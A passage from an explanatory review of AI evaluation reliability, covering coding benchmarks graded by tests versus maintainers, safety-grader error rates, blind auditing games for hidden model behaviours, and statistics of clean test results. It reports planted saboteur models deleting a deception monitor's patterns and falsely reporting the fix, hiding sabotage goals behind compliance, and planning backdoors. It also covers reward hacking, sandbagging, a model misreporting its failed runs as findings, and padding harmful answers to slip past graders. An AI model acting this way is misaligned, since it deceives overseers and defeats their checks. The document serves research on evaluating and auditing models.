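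Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests missed these bugs. Maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to check. The rejections weren't mostly over minor flaws. Even when METR counted every change that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable as a pass, the models' scores were only about half their test scores.

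METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The study covers a single benchmark, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the best ones. The maintainers' scores seemed to improve more slowly than the test scores, but the evidence is weak. The difference is within the noise when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release.

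METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, had found a similar pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and its code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its changes and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four. Passing the tests did little to predict documentation or formatting problems, which were about as common in changes that passed as in changes that failed, but this comparison includes only four passing changes.

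### Tests that reject correct work

Graders can also fail work that deserves to pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138 problems.

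The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task is to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests try to load a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description didn't mention. For example, a developer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The task description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

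OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the 500, and there may be more among those OpenAI didn't audit. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

METR found fewer of these errors. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem. The two findings are compatible because a badly written test can reject a change that was wrong anyway, and because METR didn't select the problems that were hardest for models.

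Flawed tests can also reward a model for having seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

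The audit also serves as a comparison of automated and human checking. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, a flaw that hides failures by letting incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-led review. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the benchmark may have more broken tasks than either review found.

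### Two models that tie until people grade them

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65% when Epoch graded them and four other models by hand on tasks from its own work. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

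*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round with slightly older models, describes a rubric for each task that lists what Epoch would expect from an employee. The score is the share of the list that the model's work satisfies, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. A score of 65% is still a failure, because somebody has to find and fix everything else, and the satisfied items may be the easy ones.

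In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program that checked only for data and a clearly stated finding would have passed the report, but someone who runs experiments for a living would probably wonder why so many answers were missing.

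Epoch's tasks differ from the benchmarks in content as well as in being graded by hand, so hand grading doesn't explain all of the 17-point gap. Fable may be better at the sort of work Epoch does. METR's comparison is cleaner because the tests and the maintainers graded the same code. Still, Epoch's result shows that two models with the same benchmark score can differ a lot in how much correction their work needs.

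Hong also reports that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This counts against replacing the human graders with a model, which most developers do when they test for harmful answers.

### How often safety graders are wrong

A word search is a worse substitute for human graders than an AI model is. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a search for fixed phrases labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of those that a Claude model had identified as unsafe.

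Three studies from 2025 and 2026 give enough data to calculate how often a model grader's verdicts on harm differ from people's. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 answers. For *SARSteer* (2025), which concerns models that accept audio, people labelled 500 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) covers 5,000 decisions, each about whether one answer contained one type of harm.

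| Study | Harmful, according to people | Harmful cases the grader missed | Harmless cases it flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | About 195 of 270 | 13% | 13% | 94% |
| *SARSteer* | 186 of 500 | 2% | 14% | 81% |
| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 146 of 5,000 | 52% | 5% | 23% |

The 13% in the top row is higher than the 9.6% false negative rate reported in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, which concludes that the grader misses one violation in ten. The paper divides the 26 misses by all 270 answers, including the harmless ones. Dividing by the harmful answers alone gives 13%, or about one in eight.

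The bottom row has the lowest rate of false flags but by far the worst precision, because harm was so rare. The grader wrongly flagged 5% of the 4,854 harmless cases, producing 233 false alarms compared with 70 correct detections. It was right about 94% of the time overall, but a grader that called everything harmless would have been right 97% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a safety grader when most answers are safe, as they usually are.

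These studies used different definitions of harm and different material, so the table can't show which grader is best. It does show that the errors can go in either direction. In the *SARSteer* sample, the grader called 45% of answers harmful and people called 37% harmful. In the 270 answers that the safety experts labelled, the grader's figure was about 66% and the experts' was about 72%. A developer who hasn't compared a grader with people on similar answers doesn't know whether its reported rate is too high or too low. (Missed failures also weaken any statistical limit that a developer calculates from a clean result.)

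### The same harm in a different style

A grader that does well on one set of answers can do much worse when the wording changes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models built for safety grading on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, using the majority verdict of three people as the correct label. Another model then rewrote the answers as stories. A person who labelled the stories without seeing the original labels gave the same label every time, so the rewriting hadn't removed the harm.

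In a separate test, they kept the original answers but added harmless text before and after each one. This simulates a model, or an attacker controlling it, that tries to get harmful content past the grader. The graders missed these numbers of harmful answers:

| Grader | Missed, out of 50: original answers | Rewritten as stories | Harmless text added at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 18 | 6 |
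| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 50 |

WildGuard had the best results on the original answers, but it missed every harmful answer when harmless text surrounded it. HarmBench's grader handled that change but missed three times as many harmful answers when they were written as stories. It also missed 94% of them when Eiras and colleagues added a very long harmless passage to the end. Choosing a grader by its score on ordinary answers can therefore lead to one that is easy to fool.

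Unlike some other style changes, turning the answers into bulleted lists slightly improved all four graders' accuracy. Answer length may matter less when nobody is trying to fool the grader. A long answer was not the main explanation for any of the 76 misses in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*.

Attacks also cause false alarms. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models, used a grader to pick out the harmful answers, and had people label 6,642 of those answers. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper prints the percentages the wrong way round, but its description of the labels fits these counts.) They counted an answer as harmful even if it gave only partial help with disclaimers or its instructions wouldn't work.

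A grader's false alarms inflate measured success rates most for attacks that make many attempts. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the answer most likely to count as harmful. If all 10,000 answers are harmless but the grader wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will flag about ten, and the attack will count as a success.

The paper's title comes from a further test, in which four graders were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. Two of them, HarmBench's grader and LLaMA Guard 3, had been right 83% and 92% of the time on the original answers that Eiras and colleagues used. But the further test was unusually hard because another grader had already flagged every answer in it, so it had none of the obvious refusals that any grader gets right. It also doesn't measure how many harmful answers that first grader missed,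 since nobody labelled the answers it had passed.

### Where context and specialist knowledge matter

In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, 63 of the 76 harmful cases that the grader missed involved answers framed as education or explanation. Alarming words caused another 143 errors, all of them safe answers flagged as harmful. Two AI models sorted the errors into types, so the exact counts may be slightly off. The *SARSteer* grader also flagged safe answers because of their topic. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, safety experts caught subtle harms that the grader had missed.

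Graders therefore seem to do best when an answer sounds as harmful as it is, which is usually true of bomb instructions. The bromide answer sounds more like a chemistry lesson, and recognising the danger takes some medical knowledge.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that models are generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at identifying explicit harms such as violence. The study had no expert answers to compare the models' verdicts with, so it relied on how often the models contradicted themselves and one another. Contradictory verdicts can't all be right, but some of the inconsistency may come from questions that experts would also disagree on, as the three psychiatrists did about suicide and self-harm.

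Giving the grader an expert's answer helps a lot. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded answers to legal questions by comparing them with official answers. It agreed with people 88% of the time and accepted only about 3% of the wrong answers. Its main fault was strictness, as it rejected 15% of the correct answers, including some that were accurate but short on detail. The official answers also helped the human graders. Two of the researchers agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88), and according to the paper, the grading didn't need specialist legal training.

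Much of the expert's knowledge can therefore go into the test before the grader runs, but only for questions that an expert has already answered. When an auditing agent makes up questions as it goes, the grader has no official answer to compare with the reply.

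## Can automated auditors find a hidden behaviour without human help?

Auditing agents can find some hidden behaviours without human help, but they aren't reliable. In a test on 56 models, agents with the best tools identified the hidden behaviour in a little over half of their attempts. In a smaller test, an agent gathered clear evidence against three saboteurs but exposed only one in its report, while a person who read the agent's transcripts caught all three.

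Both tests were blind auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. As with software faults, planting the behaviour makes it possible to score the auditors, but those who score well may not do as well on behaviours that arose by accident.

### Four human teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a secret motive. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, another AI that scores answers as a human judge might. Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught this version of Haiku that the errors were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

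The target also exploited the other five errors, so Anthropic concluded that it had learned a general motive to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. It added chocolate to omelette recipes and, when asked why, gave a vague explanation about flavour.

The teams began with an open-ended investigation. Anthropic then told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded. On the best team, one researcher took only 90 minutes to find the crucial evidence, a small set of training documents describing the reward model errors.

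The three successful teams had the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. Anthropic thinks the three teams succeeded because they had access to the training data. A team that found the documents about reward model errors could read the full list in them, or ask the model to recite everything it knew about those errors.

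The fourth team's failure is weak evidence that nobody could solve the game by talking to the model. In the LessWrong comments on Anthropic's post about the game, one reader doubted that the team was as good as professional jailbreakers. One of the researchers acknowledged in the same comments that the training documents had plausibly made the audit easier. When the model wrote freely from an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs revealed something about the reward model errors. A real model might have no such documents in its training data, and might be unable to explain its own behaviour even if it were willing.

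### Agents on the same model

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same challenge to an auditing agent. The agent could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which show some of what happens inside a model. It solved the challenge in 13% of attempts. Its main weakness was fixating on an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and automatically pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

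More attempts alone should raise the success rate, as they do with jailbreaks. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 43% of the time, and at least one of ten about 75% of the time. Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents, so 42% is a little disappointing. Perhaps the agents tended to fail in the same way, or perhaps some found the answer but the pooling step missed it.

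All three human teams with access to the training data solved the game, so people did better than the agents. But three teams are a tiny sample, and each team could share the work among several researchers. The agents' scores may also be slightly inflated, because Anthropic used this game while developing them. The agents sometimes lost track of what they had learned earlier in a long investigation, which is less of a problem for people.

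Anthropic introduced two other agents at the same time, one of which builds a test for a behaviour from a description of it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. The 88% can't be compared directly with the 13% because the tasks were different, but the results are consistent with agents being better at checking for a behaviour described to them than at working out which behaviour to look for.

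The third agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It needed human help, because a person had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced.

In 2026, a newer agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the same game without the target's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent won between 12% and 15% of the time when it had a new tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, and less than 3% of the time without that tool, even with other interpretability tools. The human team that lacked the training data never solved the game, but it also couldn't look inside the model, so these wins don't show that the agent was better than the team.

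In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the paper behind that announcement, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also tested agents that had access to training data. Giving the agents more of it made them worse. Agents that could search only the text from the earliest stage of training found the crucial documents almost immediately. Agents with data from every stage mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they assumed that bad behaviour comes from there. That assumption is generally reasonable but was wrong for this model.

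### Fifty-six models

Testing agents on a single planted motive can't show much about which behaviours they tend to miss. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 target models, covering 14 behaviours in four versions each. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The models rarely admit to their behaviour when asked.

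The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After investigating a target, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a grader decided whether any was right. It made 16 attempts at each target with each set of tools. According to the announcement in March 2026, it succeeded in about 37% of attempts when it could only chat with the target. The best tools raised this above 50%.

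The Sheshadri and colleagues paper gives slightly different figures:

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Three ways of getting unusual output from the target, used by the agent itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
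| A version of the target adjusted to be more honest | 22.3% |

The scoring was generous, since a successful attempt could include nine wrong guesses. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten. (Some of the "wrong" guesses may have described real faults, because the original model had quirks of its own that nobody had planted.)

Agents easily found behaviours that appear in almost every conversation, such as flattery. They did much worse on behaviours that depend on the situation, because an agent cannot name a behaviour it never triggers. For example, agents that only chatted with the target rarely found its favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. One of the more successful tools had the target write messages as if it were the user, and in some of them the "user" claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then made that claim itself and saw the target's feedback change.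 With this tool, the agent identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Agents' success depended about as much on how the researchers had planted the behaviour as on which tools the agents used. Across all the tools, agents succeeded an average of 51.3% of the time on the easiest of the four versions and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest version, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The 58% is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would succeed on another model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which version is most like a future model with a real problem.

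### Evidence that agents waste

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often barely used the tool it was given. One tool has the target continue a piece of raw text instead of answering a message, which can reveal things its chat replies wouldn't. In two-thirds of the attempts where the agent had this tool, it never used it. When a helper model wrote the prompts and ran them all, the same technique became the most successful in the table.

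Other tools misled the agent. The version of the target adjusted to be more honest often reported faults that it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Petri's transcripts were also misleading, because most of Petri's standard scenarios concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the 14 behaviours. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents that read them used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself.

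The Petri material helped with some behaviours. In 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, agents identified a tendency to agree with users who were wrong. But they identified excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, down from 60. The agents seem to have relied on the findings they were given instead of also searching for themselves, as they should have.

Agents also misread good evidence or failed to follow it up. One target becomes much more peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agents took it for sycophancy and missed the behaviour. Another target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. An interpretability tool gave the agents a strong clue by pointing to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they asked generic questions about puzzles and coding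 and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating.

A person might have done better with the same clues, but AuditBench has no human baseline. Getting one would be very hard, because 16 attempts on each of 56 models means 896 audits for every set of tools, and a person who has learned the answer can't repeat the same audit. People might also fail on many of these models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a human team couldn't reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

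Better tools have since raised the agents' score slightly. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. Agents using the add-on succeeded in 59% of attempts on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the paper's comparison. The add-on's lead may be smaller, since the AuditBench paper reports 58% for its best tool.

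The add-on got correct descriptions from 50 of the 56 models (89%), so much of the evidence still went unused. This is probably partly because the add-on also produces many false confessions, tending to make up a behaviour when applied to a model with none planted. On a copy of the model from the March 2025 game, it revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the motive behind them. Another new method, in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, substantially improved results on models trained with documents about their behaviour but hardly helped on models trained with example conversations.

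### Three saboteurs among five models

Anthropic uses its Claude models to write research code, generate training data and help assess new models. A model that sabotaged this work could make its successors less safe. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind auditing game with five models, which tested whether the company's usual audit would catch such a saboteur before release.

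All five were variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. The other two were harmless. One of the sabotaging models was trained on examples of blatant destruction and two were trained mostly on subtler examples, but all three sometimes did things that were clearly not accidents.

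Anthropic's internal version of Petri audited each model with the same settings as in a real audit. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. It scored every transcript on several measures, including misaligned behaviour and unprompted sabotage of Anthropic, then averaged the scores and wrote an overall report on each model. Bowman, who reviews such material in the company's real audits, had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs.

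The agent's report and average scores clearly exposed the most destructive saboteur. The other two looked no worse than the harmless models, and the agent didn't identify them as saboteurs in its reports. Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

Bowman found the evidence in the agent's transcripts, not by questioning the models himself. The agent had usually scored and summarised the individual transcripts correctly. With two hours for five models, or 24 minutes each, he could read only a small fraction of the transcripts, so he chose those with the highest scores. The scores for bizarre behaviour were especially useful, even though they didn't measure sabotage directly.

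Some of what the agent had collected was strong evidence of sabotage. In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a program that monitored AI outputs for signs of deception and kept running out of memory and crashing. The model deleted the patterns the program searched for, so that it would run but detect nothing, and reported that the problem was fixed.

In another transcript, an employee pressured a different saboteur to release an AI model without authorisation. The saboteur correctly refused, so a grader that looked only at its actions would have passed it. But its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the possibility that refusing would earn trust useful for later sabotage.

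Bowman's human review also missed some evidence, which Treutlein and colleagues later described. When prompted to continue a sentence about its next deployment, one of the saboteur models wrote that it planned to put vulnerabilities and backdoors in Anthropic's systems.

### How an average hides a saboteur

Averaging thousands of scores can make even very strong evidence disappear. Suppose that an agent produces 2,100 transcripts of a saboteur and scores each from 1 to 10 for misbehaviour. Ten of them show obvious sabotage and score 10, while the other 2,090 score 2. The average is:

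(10 × 10 + 2,090 × 2) / 2,100 ≈ 2.04

A harmless model that scored 2 every time would average 2.00. Nobody would delay a release over a difference of 0.04. If scores typically vary by about one point between transcripts, chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.03 between two identical models.

A harmless model can even have a worse average than the saboteur, despite the saboteur having ten transcripts that would each alarm anyone who read them. This happens if the harmless model is a bit odd and scores 3 instead of 2 on one transcript in 20, which makes its average 2.05. In the real experiment, all five models often misbehaved in minor, erratic ways, and Treutlein and colleagues think this probably made the sabotage hard to see in the averages.

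Counting the transcripts that score 10 would work much better in this example, since the saboteur has ten and the harmless model has none. But judge models make mistakes, and if this one wrongly gave a 10 to one harmless transcript in 200, a harmless model would have about ten too. A person, or perhaps a better agent, would have to read the transcripts to tell real sabotage from false alarms.

The written reports lost evidence in a similar way. The agent had to condense thousands of transcripts into a short account of each model, and many of the transcripts contained something mildly concerning. For two of the saboteurs, the agent triggered the sabotage and recognised it in summaries of single transcripts, but left the clear examples out of the overall report. On AuditBench, by contrast, agents often failed to trigger the behaviour, or triggered it and misread it.

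### How far the saboteur result goes

One auditor, Bowman, classified five models. Someone guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation, especially given how confident he was. But the result doesn't show how well a less experienced reviewer would do. Bowman also had a narrower task than AuditBench's agents. He had to decide whether each model was a saboteur, while they had to work out what was wrong without that hint.

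The harmless models were unusually erratic, which made the automated scores look less useful than they might be in practice. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the scores alone would have identified all three saboteurs if the comparison had been with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less. Auditors can make that comparison in a real audit. However, it would have worked here because the saboteurs were also erratic. A saboteur that otherwise behaved as well as a released model would be much harder to spot from its average score.

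Treutlein and colleagues think the main limitation is that the sabotage was too open. The saboteurs were not trained to evade the audit, and they also caused some damage in coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. A more careful saboteur could slightly underperform in ways that looked like honest mistakes. No single transcript would then prove sabotage, so auditors would have to look for a pattern across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their current agents do this effectively. A saboteur might also recognise the audit and behave well until it was over.

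Still, the agent did well to find the sabotage at all. The two subtler sabotaging models did something blatant in less than 1% of a sample of ordinary users' coding tasks, but the agent created situations that exposed them. It held 2,100 conversations with each model, which a person working alone could not have done.

### Newer agents and a real incident

Later in 2026, researchers tested twelve newer models on a real incident, with no planted behaviour (*How good are slop vestigators*). Another group had discovered a swarm of OpenAI's agents using an obscure German wiki as a message board, and had published a report along with the wiki's records. The models had to work out what had happened from those records, each with at most two hours and 3,000 words. Covering 38 findings from the human report counted for 70% of the score, and the quality of the opening summary counted for 30%.

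Claude Opus 5 had the best average, 51.5%, although an older model took over partway through some of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra only 38.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 refused the task, so it has no score. These scores don't mean the best model found half of what the people found, because a finding earned nothing unless the grader thought the model had covered more than half of it. The human report also had about 5,000 words of prose, well over the models' limit. And because that report was the reference set, a model got no credit for discovering something the people had missed.

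Part of Astra's problem was that its shorter report omitted facts it had found, even though they mattered to the human investigators. When the researchers asked for a 5,000-word version, its coverage rose by six percentage points, twice as much as any other model's.

OpenAI's models were also worse than the others at tracing the swarm to an AI company. They did about as badly on average when the researchers edited the records to make the agents look like Anthropic's, so bias towards OpenAI probably doesn't explain the result. In the comments, one of the researchers found it strange that OpenAI's top models never suggested that the swarm might be a company's own agents, used internally, when weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 5 did.

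The models also had a large advantage over the human investigators because they were given the incident's records, while the humans first had to discover that there had been an incident. One reader pointed out that much of the difficulty in another recent investigation was noticing that the data was incomplete, asking for more and deciding which logs to trust.

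## How much does a clean result prove about rare failures?

A clean result, meaning a test run that found no failures, limits how common failures can be, but the limit depends on the size of the test. A clean run of a few hundred prompts is good evidence against a failure that happens one time in 50, but almost no evidence against one that happens one time in 10,000.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a chatbot fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that testers send it n prompts, each an independent trial. The chance that they see no failure is:

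(1 − p)^n

Testers with a clean result can ask how large p would have to be to make that result surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n cases finds no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This is called the rule of three, and it works well for samples of more than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications.

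AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/520, or 0.58%. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be one in 10,000. At that rate, the model would still pass all 520 prompts about 95% of the time (0.9999^520), yet it would fail about 100 times in a million uses. Testers would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

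The bound also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, each prompt reveals a failure with probability p/2, so the bound doubles to 6/n, or about 1.2% for 520 prompts. A miss rate that high is plausible, since one of the safety graders described earlier missed 52% of harmful answers. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly patients in a trial were checked for harm, as well as how many patients there were.

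Sometimes readers can't calculate a bound because a developer reports a 0% failure rate without giving the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that such a figure may not mean zero failures. Four failures in 1,000 trials also round to 0%.

### Why the same test is strong evidence about one failure and weak about another

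The rule of three doesn't tell testers how much a clean result should change their minds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model has an elevated failure rate, p₁. Under the other, it has an acceptable rate, p₀, which Kaur usually sets at half of p₁. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate:

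Likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. The table applies the formula to a clean run of 520 prompts, for a tester who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely:

| Elevated rate and acceptable rate | Chance of a clean result if elevated | Chance if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the elevated rate afterwards |
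|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 49% |

The clean result lowers the probability of an elevated rate from 50% to 7% for the common failure. It barely changes that probability for the rarest failure, because the test would probably have been clean whether or not the rate was elevated.

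The ratio compares only the two rates the tester chose. In the top row, a clean result is unlikely even at the acceptable rate, so a sensible tester would suspect that the true rate is well below 0.5% or that the grader is broken.

To cut the odds of the elevated rate tenfold, testers need 458 clean prompts in the top row, 4,602 in the middle one and 46,049 in the bottom one. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts and concludes that, below a certain failure rate, no feasible benchmark can provide enough evidence of safety. OpenAI has already analysed about 1.3 million conversations in one study, but a higher limit would only lower that failure rate, since each tenfold drop in the rate still requires about ten times as many prompts.

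When failures are rare, finding one is much more informative than finding none. In the bottom row, a single failure in 520 prompts would nearly double the odds of the elevated rate. Kaur finds that when failures are common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. In the top row, both results favour the acceptable rate, because testers would expect about five failures at the elevated rate.

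### Similar prompts count for less

The people who build benchmarks often write many prompts from a few templates. If a model refuses a request for a scam email, it will probably refuse nine close paraphrases too, so the paraphrases add less information than nine unrelated requests would. Statisticians estimate how many independent prompts a test is worth by dividing the number of prompts by this factor:

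1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 520 prompts come in groups of 10 with a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so they are worth about 274 independent prompts and the bound rises from 0.58% to about 1.1%. In groups of 25 with the same correlation, they are worth about 153, and the bound is about 2%. With a perfect correlation, each group counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains.

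Real correlations can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models mention in their answers, collected 2,400 responses, 20 to each prompt. The correlation was 0.258, so the responses provided only as much information as 407 independent ones. That study wasn't a safety test, and Kaur treats the formula as an approximation. When every answer passes, the results don't vary, so testers can't estimate the correlation from them and have to use a figure from another test.

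Paraphrases aren't always redundant, though. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. One rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

Results are also harder to interpret when a test samples several responses to each prompt but reports only how many prompts produced a harmful one. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged harmful from its Claude 2 model. Kaur calculates a range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

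### A search that separates safe models from unsafe ones

A good attacker can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur's formula also works for a whole red-teaming campaign if p₁ becomes the chance that the campaign breaks an unsafe model and p₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. Suppose these are 90% and 10%. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is:

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.11

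One unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of fixed prompts and an acceptable one fails on 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean answers.

Suppose the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones. The ratio is 1, so neither a success nor a failure helps to tell the two kinds apart. An attack that breaks every model therefore can't show which one is safer. A small difference between the rates helps only a little. If they are 90% and 85%, five independent failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence that a model is acceptable than one failed campaign with rates of 90% and 10%.

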